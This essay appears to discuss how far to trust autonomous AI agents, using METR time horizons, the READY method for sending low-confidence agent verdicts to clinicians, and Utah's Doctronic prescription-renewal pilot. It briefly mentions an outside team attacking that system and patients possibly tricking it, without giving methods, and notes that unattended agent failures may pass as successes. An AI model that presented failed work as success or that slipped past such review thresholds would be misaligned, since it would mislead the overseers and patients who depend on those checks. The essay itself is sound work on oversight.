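One way to choose an agent's scope is by task length. The research organisation METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each agent's success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

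The two are far apart. Metavert lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The margins of error overlap, so this may be chance, but a company that wants a model to work unattended should not choose one by its 50% horizon, the better-known figure.

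These models are no longer the newest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the tasks behind this table, so the 17.4 hours for the early Mythos model is only a rough figure. For the models in METR's file, the 80% horizon was roughly a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the same range held for a newer model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 2.4 to 6 hours.

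A 50% success rate can be good enough if someone checks the work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking the agent's version takes 20 minutes. Even if half the attempts are useless and the person has to start again, they spend an average of 1 hour 50 minutes per task. But when the agent works unattended, nobody catches the failures. At the 80% horizon, a company that gives an agent 50 tasks a week should expect ten failures, and some of them may look like successes.

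Most operators would want a success rate above 80%. If METR's curve for the early Mythos model held at higher success rates, the agent would reach 95% on tasks of about 27 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 3 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. The extrapolation may also be wrong. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Splitting a half-hour job into three-minute pieces may therefore not make the agent much more reliable.

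Task length is also a crude guide to what an agent can do. METR reports that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could leave the reliable third to the agent if it knew which tasks those were, but it couldn't identify them from a time limit alone.

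Figures from OpenAI's own staff, published in the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), support the same conclusion. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. An AI company could sensibly leave the checks to an agent and keep the inference code for engineers.

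Real work also seems harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These are one commentator's estimates, and some of the tasks staff gave the agents may have been impossible. But even if the gap were much smaller, a company would still have to measure success on its own tasks.

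### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose judging the whole workflow, including the cases that people review. Their method, READY, looks for the cheapest way of sending cases to reviewers that meets a target for correct results, then tests it on new cases.

Researchers mainly at the data company Scale AI tested an AI agent on 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, applies the medical definition, and gives one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data, or medically unclear) with a confidence level. Verdicts below a confidence threshold go to a clinician.

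Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems with a target of 76% correct. They set each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target for safety, and tested it on the other half. To pass, a system had to show with 95% confidence that it met the target. Fifteen did. Here are five of the 16:

| System | Correct working alone | Cases sent to people | Correct overall | Lowest reviewer success rate that still passes |
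|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Fails at any rate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence scores were a worse guide to which of its answers were wrong. Across all 16 systems, a system's accuracy was practically unrelated to how well it ranked its own answers by likelihood of being correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, none of which worked as a threshold for human review, so it passed only by sending every case to a person.

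How much review a model needs depends partly on luck. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and better at ranking its answers, but 61.9% of its answers needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because the nearest threshold it could use was much stricter than necessary.

No clinician reviewed the cases, so the "correct overall" column depends on an assumption by Chatrath and colleagues that reviewers would get 90% of them right, however hard they were. They acknowledge that the cases an agent sends on may be harder than average, and they report how far reviewers' accuracy could fall before each system fails, which makes the results much more useful. Sonnet 5 would still pass if accuracy were well below 90%. GPT-5.6-Luna would fail at 88%, and a hospital could easily see a drop of that size if the hard cases reached tired people.

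If the 90% figure is right, clinicians who reviewed everything would also score 90%, higher than any arrangement that leaves some verdicts to the agent. With Sonnet 5, about 16% of the verdicts that nobody reviewed were wrong. Leaving those verdicts to the agent saves about 70% of the reviews but raises total risk compared with reviewing everything. That may be a good trade-off for research on old records, but it would be a bad one for deciding whom to treat.

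READY's hospital test also covers only handovers made after the agent has finished, which lets the researchers try many thresholds on the same saved runs. If a person could step in partway through, the rest of the run would change, and the researchers would have to run the agent again for each arrangement. Their framework does allow for these earlier handovers.

### Utah's automatic prescription renewals

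In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. Fortune (2026) reports that the state hopes to cut costs, prevent gaps in treatment and reduce doctors' workloads, especially in rural areas.

Utah's AI system for renewing prescriptions has narrow limits, and software can enforce many of them. The system may renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug, and each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It also may not renew pain management drugs, ADHD drugs or injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

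A patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their health, and the system checks the prescription in a national pharmacy database. If nothing looks wrong, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Pharmacists can also send any renewal back to a doctor.

The state planned to widen the system's independence in three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says phase one covers the first 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review says it covers the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs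 would average little more than one per drug.

The first results came out in May 2026, after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the system had worked alone, it would have renewed six or seven prescriptions in every 100 requests against a physician's judgement.

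That figure may overstate the risk, because physicians also disagree with one another and an unneeded blood test is less serious than a dangerous drug. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the disagreements reported by then as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The figure could also understate the risk. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and if they saw the system's recommendation first, automation bias may have made them agree too readily. The sample was small, and the state has begun an independent review.

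The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Because a licensed practitioner had to authorise every prescription in phase one, this record shows that the system and the physicians were safe together, but not what the system would do alone.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its AI prescription-renewal pilot. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. This addresses the concern about patients in phase one, but not about those in later phases. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of licensing felt blindsided by the pilot.

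Critics fear that patients with addictions will trick the system, and that it will miss subtle signs a doctor would notice. The enforced limits protect fairly well against the first danger. An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the state says hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances. A drug list does not protect against missed signs. Someone who has taken the same blood pressure tablets for years may now have failing kidneys, and the system will detect this only if it asks the right question and the patient knows the answer.

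The 28% are the hard cases, and they go to licensed physicians, which is much better than leaving patients to look elsewhere. In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported a $4 fee for an AI renewal and a free video visit for patients whom the system did not clear. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* now lists AI renewals as free and video visits at $39 or the patient's insurance copayment. If patients whom the system turns away have to pay for the visit, some may go without their tablets. The state should count the patients who do, because a missed month of treatment is part of the total risk.

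### When to widen the scope

Companies have good reasons to give agents more tasks. Each one saves labour, and models improve so quickly that last year's limits soon seem too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he hopes the system will take over many routine medical tasks, including ordering tests and analysing the results. That would be a bigger change than it sounds, because renewing a prescription continues a decision that a doctor has already made, while interpreting a test result helps to make a new one.

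Anthropic argues that existing models could already handle more independence than people give them. It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks of nearly five hours with Claude Code usage, where only one in 1,000 runs lasted more than about 42 minutes. It also notes that the two numbers measure different things. A stronger objection is that METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate. At 80%, the figure drops to 49 minutes, according to Metavert, so users who closely monitored long jobs were probably being sensible.

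Anthropic's best evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Narrow limits also add to total risk with every task they leave to people who make more mistakes than the agent would.

An operator should therefore widen the scope when it has evidence about the tasks it wants to add. Success on the old tasks is weak evidence, because operators usually automate the easiest ones first. If Doctronic wanted to add the interpretation of test results, it could have the system and a doctor write separate interpretations of the same results, then compare them. As with random checks of unread X-rays, about 300 cases without a serious mistake would be enough to conclude that the rate of serious mistakes is below 1%, and each kind of test would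 need its own 300.

The operator also needs to measure how well people do on the cases that remain. Widening the agent's scope takes the easier cases away from reviewers and leaves them a harder mix, so READY's fixed 90% and measurements made under the old limits don't establish how well reviewers will do under the new ones.

An agent needs a new test when its model is updated, even if its task list stays the same. The new model could get more answers right but be worse at assigning lower confidence to its mistakes, and the old confidence threshold would then let more of them through. Chatrath and colleagues recommend running the agent again whenever the model, its tools or the kind of cases changes. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the operator can recalculate from the old results. Retesting is demanding when companies release new models every few months, and operators may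 be tempted to assume that a better model is safer in every respect.

Utah's phases are a sensible way to expand the AI's role, provided the state uses the results to decide when each phase ends. Reviewing renewals after they are issued suits drugs for which a mistaken 30-day supply does little harm before someone notices. Physicians should keep checking renewals beforehand for drugs that can injure a patient within days, even if the average results look good.
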